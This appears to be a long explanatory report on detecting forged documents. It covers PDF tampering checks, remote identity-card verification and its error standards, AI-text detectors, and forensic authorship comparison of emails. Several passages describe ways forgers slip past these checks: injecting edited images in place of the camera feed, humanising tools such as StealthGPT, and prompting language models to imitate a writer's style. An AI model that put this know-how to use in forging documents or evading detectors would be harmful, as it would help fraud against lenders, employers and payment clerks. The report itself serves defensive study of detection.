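Millet and colleagues report only three cases, so they offer no error rates. One was a file containing malicious code, which is unrelated to authenticity. The falsified certificate scored 54 out of 100, which the program rates as high risk. An unaltered letter scored 33, or moderate risk, mainly because it lacked a type of metadata that many legitimate programs never write. One forgery and one genuine file are too few to set a threshold.

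*A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (Grobler, Makura and Venter, 2025) describes another prototype, which uses a PDF's page objects to detect changes to text, images or metadata. Detecting a change does not establish who made it or why. A bank may add a digital signature to its own statement after creating it, and a customer may add a comment or combine several files.

### Comparing a file with its issuer's habits

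What an oddity in a PDF means depends on how the supposed issuer normally makes its files. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea. The paper shares two researchers with the three-case study, and its system was also designed for sick-leave certificates. The system learns from genuine certificates which fonts and programs an issuer uses, how many revisions its files normally have, and whether they always contain a QR code. It then checks each new file for departures from that profile.

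Each departure from the issuer's habits has a fixed number of points, and the final score comes mostly from the worst one. A score up to 49 means the file is consistent with those habits, 50 to 69 means a person reviews it, and 70 or more means it is judged falsified. In one test, somebody had changed the date on a certificate and restored the original metadata, but the file contained a font that the issuer never used, which scored 58.5. The report shows the reviewer the fonts found and the fonts expected.

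Because real certificates contain health data, the researchers invented two issuers with different habits. They made 30 genuine test certificates for each and forged every one in six ways:

| Test files | Flagged with the issuer's profile | Flagged with general rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine certificates | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Five simpler types of forgery | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Forgery that matched the issuer's profile | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

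The general rules could not distinguish genuine files from forged ones because they gave every file the same score, 49.5. One of the invented issuers adds a revision to each certificate when signing it, so a rule that treats any later revision as suspicious flags all of that issuer's genuine files. This is good evidence that a file check needs to take the issuer into account.

This test is poor evidence of an error rate because the rules are fixed and every file of the same type from the same issuer had the same outcome. The 300 successes therefore amount to ten distinct tests, and the 60 genuine files to two. The system was also told the correct issuer each time, but a lender may have to identify the issuer from a document that the forger controls. The system placed only 30 of the 300 flagged forgeries in the falsification band, so most would still need a human decision.

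The careful forgeries are the more serious problem because they matched everything in the profile and scored zero, the same as the genuine files. El Jakani and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect a document that a forger recreates with the issuer's own tools, or a false statement that the issuer's own system produces. They suggest recording finer details of how each issuer builds its files, which would make imitation harder but not impossible.

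AI agents may make careful editing more common. *Agents That Edit Documents* (2026), an earlier study from an overlapping Scam.ai team, compared agents with a control that did not use them. According to Ren and colleagues, it established that coding agents can make requested edits to real financial PDFs. In the later loan study, 134 of the 141 planned edits passed the team's acceptance checks. Those files kept the issuers' fonts, so a check for unfamiliar fonts would have found little. The holder's name remained in some bookmarks, a mistake that a better tool could avoid.

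File profiles also need upkeep. When an issuer updates its software, its genuine documents stop matching the profile until someone approves a new one. A bank that receives statements from hundreds of issuers would have to notice each update, and it would need enough genuine examples from small issuers to build their profiles. A standard form that many programs can fill in has no single issuer for the system to profile.

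### Screenshots, printouts and scans

File checks need the file the issuer produced, and many honest people send something else. A screenshot keeps only the page's appearance, and any metadata describes the device that took it. Printing and scanning a statement has a similar effect, because the scanner's software writes a new PDF that usually contains little more than a picture of each page. Some scanners add a layer of recognised text, and a misread name in that layer can look like a mismatch between stored and displayed text.

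A printed and scanned copy of a genuine certificate would probably fail TrustPaper, because the scanner's software would not be among the programs the issuer uses and the required fonts would be missing. Under the published rules, those two mismatches would give a score of at least 63, above the 58.5 for the forgery with a foreign font. Printing and scanning that forgery would also remove its foreign font. File checks on scans and screenshots should therefore end in "no result", and an institution should count those results when it judges how much of its workload the checks cover.

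Content checks survive copying much better than file checks. A wrong total or a mismatch between two account numbers will still be there in a photograph of a printout, as long as the digits are legible. The pixel traces described in the previous section fall in between, because each new capture or compression can weaken them.

A lender's own systems can destroy file evidence, for instance if an upload page converts every document to an image and discards the original. Keeping the original costs little and lets an examiner check it if there is a dispute. When an applicant sends a screenshot of a bank statement, the lender can ask for the PDF, which most customers can download. An employer can't ask for the original file of a till receipt, because the shop gave the customer only paper.

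## Can AI-forged identity documents be detected remotely?

Governments design passports and identity cards to resist copying, so forged ones ought to be easier to catch than forged receipts or payslips. But most of the protections are designed for a checker who is holding the document. Banks and other services now let customers open accounts by photographing a passport or card with a phone, and software usually compares the portrait with a selfie.

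### What a phone can see

Makers of identity documents start with secure paper or polycarbonate and combine several printing methods, each of which leaves its own texture (Vinogradov, 2026, *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*). They then add features that are hard to copy. The table lists the main protections and what remains of each in a customer's photograph.

| Protection | What it is | What a phone photograph keeps |
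|---|---|---|
| Material and raised engraving | Paper or plastic, with details a finger can feel | A hint of texture at most |
| Ultraviolet ink | Ink that shows only under a special lamp | Nothing |
| Hologram or colour-shifting ink | A pattern that changes as the document tilts | One frozen view, though a video can show the change |
| Microprint and guilloche | Tiny lettering, and fine interwoven background lines | Something, if the picture is sharp |
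| Merged portrait and ghost image | A photo printed into the background pattern, and a fainter second copy | Most of it |
| Machine-readable zone | Lines of characters that repeat the printed details, with check digits calculated from them | Everything |
| Signed chip | The holder's details and portrait, with the issuer's digital signature | Nothing, because the phone has to read the chip by radio |

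Some features that survive a photograph are not hard to forge. The formula for the machine-readable zone's check digits is public, for example, so a mismatch exposes only a careless forger. The chip offers much stronger protection because a forger who changes the name on it cannot produce a matching signature without the issuer's secret key. But Das and colleagues note that many remote services cannot use chips, and that criminals can sometimes relay responses from a genuine chip.

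The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes alternatives to passwords, has drafted a certification test for document-checking software. Its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) requires laboratories to report results for chips and photographs separately, and vendors to explain what their software does when it cannot read a chip. That explanation matters because software that falls back on a photograph treats a forged passport with no working chip the same as a genuine one with a damaged chip.

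The draft excludes documents without physical security features because phone-based software cannot effectively detect fraud in them. Payslips and invoices also lack these features, though they are not identity documents.

### Fooling the camera or bypassing it

A forged identity document can reach the software in two ways. In a presentation attack, someone holds a physical fake, a printout or a screen in front of the camera. In an injection attack, someone feeds the software a forged image or video in place of the camera's output. If a service accepts uploaded files, an injection attack may take no technical skill.

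Many identity-document detectors are designed to catch presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a copy of a document. They look for the ripple pattern of a photographed screen, or for the printer dots or wrong surface of a printed copy. An injected image, which is fed to the verification system in place of the camera's picture, can lack these signs because making it doesn't require photographing a copy. If someone photographs a genuine card and uses an AI model to change only the name, the rest of the picture still has authentic plastic, reflections and camera noise. A wholly generated image contains no real card, but it also lacks signs of copying because nobody has printed it or shown it on a screen.

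Remote examiners are left with the same kinds of evidence that receipts and statements offer, such as pixel traces around the edit and contradictions between fields. Printing an altered image on a plastic card and photographing the card adds new traces that presentation detectors can use. But Das and colleagues warn that good reprinting and lamination can hide some of the earlier traces.

Some defences against injection therefore examine the device as well as the picture. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires identity services to look for signs of a virtual camera, an emulated phone or a phone with its built-in protections removed. Services must also capture documents live, check that the document is physically present and analyse every image for manipulation. They must test that analysis on forged and genuine images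 and tell client organisations, on request, how many forgeries it missed. NIST sets no separate limit on missed injections, and it warns that live capture and physical-presence checks do not stop every injection attack. The FIDO Alliance has left injection to a separate document, which was still in development in February 2026.

### How testers count the errors

Most researchers in this field use the measures in ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing whether fake faces, fingers and the like can fool biometric systems. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine, or 100% minus the detection rate. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine items that the system rejects, or the false positive rate. US agencies use equivalent measures for documents, the document false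 acceptance rate (DFAR) and the document false rejection rate (DFRR).

The equal error rate is the value at the threshold where APCER and BPCER match. It is convenient for ranking detectors, but a bank is unlikely to run its software at that point. Researchers therefore also report how many genuine items a detector rejects when it may accept only 10%, 5% or 1% of attacks, and call these figures BPCER10, BPCER20 and BPCER100. A series of identity-card competitions combined them into one score:

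AVRank = 0.2 × BPCER10 + 0.3 × BPCER20 + 0.5 × BPCER100

The strictest setting counts for half, and a lower score is better.

The ISO measures assume that someone presents something to a sensor. The DeepID Challenge, a 2025 contest on injected images, used the F1 score instead. Das and colleagues say that no common framework covers both presentation and injection attacks, which makes it hard to tell whether a product is weaker against one than the other.

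### What the trials found

Privacy law and the ban on tampering with official documents make real identity cards hard to study. In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing 13 card designs in ten languages. They filled in 362 cards with made-up details and real people's faces, printed them on plastic and captured each with two phones and an office scanner, which gave 1,086 genuine images. They then used AI tools to swap faces and replace text in the captured images without reprinting them, which simulates an injection attack.

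Researchers tested TruFor and three other detectors, without training them further, on 300 genuine and 1,085 forged images. They used separate cards to set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 10% of the forgeries. At those thresholds, the detectors rejected close to half of the genuine cards in the test. The paper counts genuine cards as "positives", so its "false negatives" are genuine cards that were rejected. Two of the four detectors look for wholly generated images, so they were unlikely to detect a single altered date.

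A badly chosen threshold accounts for some of the failures. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which has an author at the detector company Scam.ai, tested 14 detectors on eight collections, including FantasyID. The detectors generally ranked altered pixels above genuine ones, with AUCs of at least 0.76, but marked almost nothing as altered at the standard threshold of 0.5. The altered area covered 0.27% to 4.17% of a typical document image, compared with the 10% to 30% assumed in ordinary photo benchmarks. Resetting the threshold with only ten local images closed 39% to 55% of the gap to the best possible threshold. This takes little work, but an institution needs some known forgeries to do it.

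In the DeepID Challenge, 26 teams worked on the FantasyID images and a private set of 20,000 real identity documents. According to Das and colleagues, off-the-shelf detectors had error rates, averaged over false positives and false negatives, of 24% to 31% on AI-replaced text and 37% to 58% on swapped faces, where guessing gives 50%. Face-swapping tools blend the edges of the new face, which removes the seam that these detectors rely on. The better entries were also trained on many kinds of forgery. No team could reliably locate the most carefully blended changes to small text fields.

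Das and colleagues ran their own test of presentation attacks in June 2026. They made 140 fake cards by replacing the faces and text with generative editing, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They added 136 images of genuine documents. The images and fakes were new to all nine detectors. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Forged cards accepted | Genuine cards rejected | Genuine cards rejected if it may accept only 1% of forged ones |
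|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 100% |
| DINOv2, a vision model trained on fake cards | 27.1% | 38.2% | 97.1% |
| Sunlight, a DeepID entry | 25.0% | 61.8% | 94.1% |
| EdgeDoc, a DeepID entry | 30.7% | 76.5% | 97.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro performs reasonably well at its normal threshold, but it rated many forgeries as genuine with such high confidence that no stricter threshold was useful. Under the competition formula, it would score 99, where 100 is the worst possible score, and GPT-5 would score 54. The two DeepID entries rejected most genuine documents. EdgeDoc was trained on FantasyID, where all the forgeries were injected, so its failure here suggests that learning to detect one kind of attack does not help with the other. The new card designs may also have contributed to its failure.

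The test was small. The published rates fit 34 genuine cards photographed four times each. If so, GPT-5's 5.9% is two cards, and the true rate could be as high as about 17%. GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5 Mini, also have identical results on forged cards, including the average confidence, which may be a copying mistake. GPT-5 was already an old model by June, when other researchers were testing GPT-5.4.

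Detectors do better when they are trained on cards from the countries they will check. In one study that Das and colleagues describe, training on 50 people's cards from each new country was enough to lower the equal error rate on real identity cards to an average of 3.1%, though the only attacks were printouts and screens. The largest public synthetic collection, *IDNet* (2024), has 837,060 images of 20 document types, and combining two detectors cut the equal error rate on it from 27.9% to 8.3%. But nobody printed or photographed those documents, so good results on them don't show that a detector can handle a phone picture.

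Evidence from real use is rare. Li and co-workers, also cited by Das and colleagues, tested a detector trained only on US cards on 20,448 Canadian identity documents from a working system. By grouping cards that looked alike, it found 276 physical forgeries, 222 of which the existing detectors had missed. The summary does not include the number of forgeries that only the existing detectors caught, so these figures do not give a detection rate for either.

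### Is the danger overstated?

Vinogradov thinks remote detection may be possible. In graduate research published in January 2026, he used publicly available image models to generate identity documents from scratch, and then to place a finished template in a realistic scene, replace a portrait or add text. The documents generated from scratch had garbled lettering and looked too clean, and prompts for a California licence repeatedly produced bears. Editing worked better, but the models still smoothed away background patterns, made microprint unreadable and altered areas he had told them to leave unchanged. Their imitation of laser engraving looked like a grey digital photo.

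He concludes that the models copy a document's general look but not the marks of its manufacture, and that the risk of forgeries that could pass a forensic examination may be overestimated. He also doubts that underground sites such as OnlyFake rely mainly on AI, despite their reputation. Pictures from a similar site, VerifTools, carried traces of ordinary editing software, and both sites seem to insert new names and faces into ready-made templates.

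This evidence is weaker than a trial because Vinogradov knew every picture was fake, chose the examples himself and reported no error rates. PCAST would not accept it as a measure of how often examiners catch such forgeries.

Das and colleagues, by contrast, describe a "Reality Gap" between the conditions of published tests and those of real services. Nearly all public collections of identity cards use mock-ups or synthetic designs, and the one derived from real documents contains only patches cut from 30 people's cards. In competitions, detectors trained on companies' private data clearly outperformed those trained on public data.

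The two positions mostly stop conflicting when the checker has only a compressed phone image. Vinogradov relies on clues in fine texture, and he accepts that blur, compression and poor light hide them. He also accepts that some verification services seem to check little beyond general appearance. A forged card can therefore look wrong under a magnifying glass and still pass in a phone image. In the June test, every detector accepted at least a quarter of the fakes except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 24.3%.

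There is still disagreement about how much higher-quality images would help. Vinogradov favours minimum resolutions and, following Singapore's financial regulator, a short video of the customer tilting the document so that the hologram moves. The video should make it harder to pass off a flat printout as a real document. It is less certain to stop an injected video, since the forger controls everything the software receives. Digital identity wallets avoid this problem because they present signed data instead of a picture.

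It is also unclear how long the visible flaws will last. Das and colleagues had a model replace text in 200 fields and found the lettering correct in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese ones and 6% of Bengali ones. Misshapen characters were then a useful clue on a Bengali card but almost useless on a British driving licence. Vinogradov's experiments also predate GPT-Image-2, whose edits to receipts and forms left few traces that TruFor could detect.

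### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security runs the most realistic trials, testing commercial products at a facility in Maryland. In an earlier round, 12 document-checking systems assessed photos of 1,000 real state-issued cards and 1,000 fakes, taken with several kinds of smartphone. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that performance depended on which state issued the card and which phone took the picture. The department advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10%, but did not publish detailed results.

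The next round ran from July 2025 to January 2026. The department's investigators supplied the fraudulent cards, and seven vendors took part under code numbers. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives some of the results. Its *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that two vendors later identified themselves.

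| System | Forged cards accepted | Genuine cards rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| System 3 | Just under 5.7% | Missed the department's threshold |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| System 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |

Five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries by the department's standard, and four rejected too many genuine cards. Only Microblink met the threshold for both. System 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine cards and more than 10% of forged ones, so if the two were equally common, a card it accepted was more likely to be forged. Incode's software rejected few genuine cards but accepted about one forgery in seven.

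A buyer who chose one of these products by its marketing could have ended up with almost any level of performance. Knowing the vendors' names would have helped, but only the two with good results had a reason to reveal theirs. The test's scope is also unclear from the coverage. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) mentions more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, while Biometric Update's account names only Maryland and California.

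These trials tested fraudulent cards in general, presented to a camera, and the published accounts mention neither AI-made fakes nor injected images. The trials are good evidence that products vary enormously even on the threat they were built for, but they cannot show how the same products would perform against an AI-edited photograph that bypasses the camera.

### How much error the rules allow

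The advice to stay below 10% became part of the current NIST guidelines, which apply to US federal agencies and which others often follow. Software that checks photographs of identity documents must have false acceptance and false rejection rates of 10% or less each. If the Homeland Security thresholds were also 10%, as the published figures suggest, only one of the seven products would have met both limits.

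NIST's limits for document checks are loose compared with its limits for face checks. It allows one false match in 10,000 for face comparison, and fewer than 7 in 100 fake faces shown to the camera may get through. A forger who could submit five different fakes to software that only just met the document limit would have a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the software judged each independently. NIST therefore also requires services to compare the machine-readable zone or barcode with the printed text, and to confirm the applicant's details with the issuer or another credible source. The error limits do not apply to cryptographic checks such as reading a chip.

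NIST's rates cover only documents that the software managed to process, so a product could meet both limits by giving no result for difficult photographs. FIDO prevents this by counting a genuine document that the software cannot process as a false rejection.

FIDO's draft also requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below 10% for both errors, at a threshold that stays fixed throughout the test. It sorts forgeries into simple fakes, better ones made with professional editing software, and expert imitations with convincing security features, and sets a separate limit of 10% for each kind. It leaves out forgeries by states and large criminal organisations, including cloned chips. FIDO describes all these figures as examples for further discussion.

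The draft calculates the upper bound with an approximation that is inaccurate for small samples. For software that accepts one of 30 forgeries, the approximation gives an upper bound of 9.8%, just low enough to pass, while an exact calculation gives about 15%. Laboratories need to test far more than 30 forgeries to support the claim that the true acceptance rate is under 10%.

The forgeries in the FIDO test are also easier to examine than most that a bank receives. Laboratories supply them as image files of at least 300 dots per inch, with little or no compression, and normally without glare, blur or damage. A bank's customers send phone photos of varying quality, so a FIDO certificate would be weak evidence that software can detect forgeries in blurred pictures, where Vinogradov's clues disappear. NIST requires services to test their software in conditions much like actual use, with the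 kinds of document their customers present, and to publish the results.

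## Can examiners tell whether a letter or email is forged?

A company's accounts department gets an email, apparently from a regular supplier, with a request to send the next payment to an account at a new bank. The clerk needs to know whether the supplier sent it, but the message is three sentences of plain text, with no pixels, hologram or sums to check. The account number will differ from the one on file whether or not the email is genuine. A typed letter on plain paper poses the same problem, since anyone can print one.

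### Why "AI wrote it" does not answer the question

Evidence that AI wrote an email doesn't show that the email is forged, because a supplier's bookkeeper may have asked a chatbot to draft a genuine one. A fraudster may also have typed a forged email himself, so evidence of human writing doesn't show that an email is genuine.

Hao, Tran and colleagues worked with the email-security company Barracuda to estimate how often fraudsters use AI (*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, 2025). They ran three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails, after calibrating the detectors on emails from before ChatGPT. They estimated that by April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of the spam and at least about 14% of the business email compromise attacks, in which someone typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. On that estimate, even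 a perfect detector of AI text could have missed up to about 86% of these attacks. AI's share has probably risen since, but honest firms also use chatbots more.

### How AI-text detectors work

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and usually choosing a likely one. People choose unlikely words more often. Some detectors therefore run a text through a language model and average how predictable each word was. GPTZero, a commercial product, also measures how much the predictability varies through the text. Binoculars, a free detector, compares the results from two related models, so that an unusual subject doesn't make AI text look human. Business emails are hard to classify this way because phrases like "please find attached" are predictable whether a person or an AI writes them.

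Other detectors, such as the commercial products Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. Pangram's developers also retrain it on the kinds of human text it tends to wrongly flag as AI-generated.

A statistical watermark requires the AI company's cooperation. Each time the model chooses a word, a secret key determines which part of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the model slightly favours those words. Anyone with the key can count them. If each word has a 50% chance of being green, a 100-word text written by a person will contain 65 or more green words about once in 570 times. In a 20-word text, the same proportion, 13 or more, occurs 13% of the time. The false positive rate can be calculated in advance, which is unusual among detection methods, but short messages give weak evidence. A forger can also use a model that has no watermark,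 so the absence of one doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

### What independent tests found

Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on output from the much older model GPT-2, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including reviews, news articles and résumés, and had four AI models write a matching passage for each. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1.

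| Detector | False positive rate | Detection rate, lowest and highest of the four AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 97.3% to 98.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 62.7% to 97.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 97.1% to 99.8% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 98.2% to 99.5% |

Pangram's measured false positive rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. Because a score of 0.5 means something different on each detector's scale, Jabarian and Imas advise buyers to decide what false positive rate they can tolerate and then adjust the threshold to meet it. With false positives capped at 0.5%, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text.

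The research group Epoch AI got similar results in July 2026 with newer AI models. At their default settings, Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on 495 human passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022. Originality.ai raised 19, 16 of them on fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the AI passages written from a simple prompt.

These results are much better than those of image detectors on documents. But the tests included no business emails, and most of the passages were far longer than a note about a bank account. For passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that the highest false positive rate in any genre was 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. Originality.ai returned an error instead of a score for some of these passages.

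### Why short messages are harder

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens when someone sets a threshold on long texts and applies it to short ones. A predictability score is an average over words, and an average of a few words varies more than an average of many. More human texts therefore land above the threshold by chance. If the average human score does not depend on length, the false positive rate is

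1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

where n₀ is the length used to set the threshold and n is the length of the new text. The number z says how many standard deviations above the human average the threshold lies at the original length, which is 2.33 for a false positive rate of 1%. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. For a text a quarter as long, the square root halves z to 1.16, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 12.2%.

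Real detectors partly followed the formula. A threshold set for the Binoculars detector to flag 5% of human texts of 200 tokens (about 150 words) flagged 29.4% of 10-token human texts. A simpler detector, based on the average likelihood of each word, flagged only 1.0% of the 10-token texts, because short human texts scored lower on its scale.

Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the false positive rate back to about 5% at every length, but detectors still missed more AI texts as the texts got shorter. With those thresholds, Binoculars caught 59.1% of AI texts at 200 tokens, 21.6% at 50 and 10.5% at 10. Janga and Zhan estimate that the simpler detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. They recommend that software report "not enough text" when it cannot reach a useful detection rate at a given length. These were free detectors built on older models. The best commercial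 ones do better, but any detector has less evidence to use in a three-sentence email than in a longer text.

Requiring a second detector to agree can reduce false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that, of 1.77 million web pages from before 2022, 5,278 were flagged by both Binoculars and an open version of Pangram. That is 0.3%, almost exactly what chance would produce if their errors were unrelated, so at least one of the two must have flagged more than 5% of the pages by itself. On AI-written text, the two tended to recognise the same items, so requiring both to agree loses fewer detections than it would if their detections were unrelated.

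### What a 1% threshold promises

In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe two detectors they built. ProseLens analyzes a document's wording, while IdeaLens uses only an outline of the content to estimate whether a person or an AI model came up with the ideas. To set each detector's threshold, they ran it on 80,000 human-written web documents, 10,000 from each of eight categories such as news articles and personal blogs, and picked the score that 1% of the documents, or 800, exceeded.

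The false positive rate is therefore 1% by construction on those documents. On any other kind of text it is a prediction, and the researchers checked it on human writing from other sources:

| Human-written texts | ProseLens | IdeaLens | Pangram 4, at its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,998 web pages from 2019 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3,909 essays by English learners | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 504 expert reviews of research ideas | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
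| Mixed collection, 1,274 texts of 500 words or more | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mixed collection, 5,895 texts under 500 words | 13.6% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

The mixed collection contains academic, news, fiction, encyclopedia and web text. All three detectors did worse on its shorter items, so some of those may not be entirely human-written. Even so, a buyer who relied on the 1% figure could have had nearly 14 times as many false alarms as expected.

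Setting a separate threshold for each category of document did not solve the problem. On the expert reviews, it raised IdeaLens's false positive rate from 2.6% to 12.1%, presumably because research reviews have little in common with the eight web categories.

Pangram, which gave the project research credits, supplied the "human" labels for the 80,000 documents. Human documents that Pangram mistook for AI text were left out, so the thresholds may be slightly too low for human writing in general.

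An accounts department could calibrate a detector on emails its suppliers sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, knowing that people wrote them. But many of those suppliers now write with AI's help.

### Text that people and AI write together

AI detectors can flag a text even if AI made only small corrections to it. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays after a language model made minor corrections, and 94.3% after the model rewrote them but kept their content. IdeaLens flagged 0.5% of the corrected essays and 2.6% of the rewritten ones. IdeaLens is therefore better for a teacher who allows help with wording, but not for the clerk, because a fraudster who invents a change of bank details has had the idea himself, even if AI writes the email.

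The false positive rate also depends on what the user counts as AI text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero rarely gave its "AI" label to essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but its false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram had high false positive rates under some definitions of AI text, and recommends testing a detector for the specific use.

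Rewriting can also hide AI text. Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that makes text look more human. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. Epoch AI gave models five passages by a real author to imitate, and the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, rising to 24% to 29% for scientific writing. New AI models also make screening less reliable, according to the title of *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026).

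### Writers with English as a second language

In 2023 Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that detectors of the time labelled more than 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but rarely flagged native speakers' writing, because simple, predictable wording looked like AI. This does not hold for the best detectors today. Pangram 4 flagged none of the 3,909 learners' essays in the table above, though the 2023 finding is often repeated as if it applied to every current detector.

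Other products may still have the problem. Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 comparison of 13 detectors whose false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and say detectors need to be calibrated and tested separately for groups such as non-native writers. Za’rour and Altakhaineh (2026) suggest that conventional academic prose by second-language writers may still attract more false flags, but they based this on features thought to trigger detectors and did not test commercial products.

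Bias could also return because people who write in a second language have more reason to let AI correct their English. Light correction was enough for Pangram 4 to flag more than half of the essays, so a foreign supplier's honest email may be flagged too.

### Comparing an email with its supposed author

Forensic authorship comparison comes closer to answering the clerk's question. A linguist compares the disputed text with texts the named person certainly wrote, looking for habits writers hardly notice, such as punctuation, small grammatical words and recurring sequences of letters. Shared subject matter is a poor guide to authorship, because any two emails about invoices have words in common. Some software therefore replaces nouns, verbs and adjectives with grammatical labels before comparing texts.

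*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes a murder case that shows how subtle writing habits can be. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie on a trip around the world, then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

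Analysts can express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed similarity if the named person wrote the text, divided by its probability if somebody else did. Software usually produces only a similarity score, and *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) says that no current method gives a well-calibrated ratio without a separate calibration step. Calibration requires pairs of texts whose authors are known. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 pairs by the same person score about as high as the pair in the case, and 4 of 1,000 pairs by different people do. The likelihood ratio is then 80 divided by 4, or 20. This does not by itself mean that the odds are 20 to 1 that the named person wrote the email, because those odds also depend on the other evidence.

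The calibration pairs have to resemble the case. Tweets would be a poor match for a supplier's email, and 700-word texts for a 40-word one. The "different people" should be plausible alternative authors, such as other bookkeepers, because two bookkeepers write more alike than a bookkeeper and a teenager do.

### When a model imitates the writer

Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of real people's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite someone else's text in each person's style. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure with several rounds of planning and drafting, and tested the rewritten texts with six comparison methods. Most of the likelihood ratios favored the conclusion that someone other than the person being imitated had written the text. The elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one.

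The evidence against the AI imitations was weakest for emails, and some methods also did poorly on ordinary human emails. One of them, LUAR, rejected AI imitations of emails 69% more often than it rejected emails by a different person. It cannot have rejected more than 100% of the imitations, so it must have rejected at most 59% of the emails by a different person. A fraudster who wrote in his own style would therefore have had a good chance of passing.

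Zeng and Nini think LUAR and another method, STAR, may partly be detecting AI text, because people repeat their favourite words and phrases and GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary. If so, the same methods could wrongly reject an email that the real bookkeeper had drafted with a chatbot. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a related worry that it is less safe to assume a person's style is stable now that people write with AI.

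Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (November 2026). They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked for a new one on a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the originals, measured with LUAR, was below the threshold that best separated pairs by the same person from pairs by different people.

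| Model | Successful imitations | Sentences copied exactly (simple / detailed prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 / 47 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 / 1 |

Gemini 3 Pro apparently succeeded largely by copying. Different sets of reviews by the same person shared only 58 identical sentences. Gupta and Ishihara distinguish copying from real imitation, but the difference doesn't matter to a fraudster. An examiner who has the earlier emails can find the copied sentences, though genuine suppliers also reuse their standard wording.

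Both experiments used prompts and writing samples rather than retraining a model on the target's writing. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open models fooled comparison software up to 78% of the time. Both experiments also tested software, so they give no error rate for forensic linguists like those in the Starbuck case. The texts they used were several hundred words long. The method suits a long resignation letter or a run of emails better than a three-sentence payment notice, which may come from a mailbox that five people share and so may have no single author to compare it with.

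### What the technical record proves

An email carries hidden data called headers. Each mail server that handles the message adds a line recording when it arrived and from which machine. A forger can invent the oldest lines, but not the ones the recipient's server adds. The sender's name and address are only text that the sending program fills in.

Domain checks tie an email to its domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. Under SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending system signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key the domain's owner has published. Changing the signed text in transit breaks the signature. DMARC checks that the domain that passed either test matches the one in the visible address, and lets the owner ask other servers to reject messages that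 fail.

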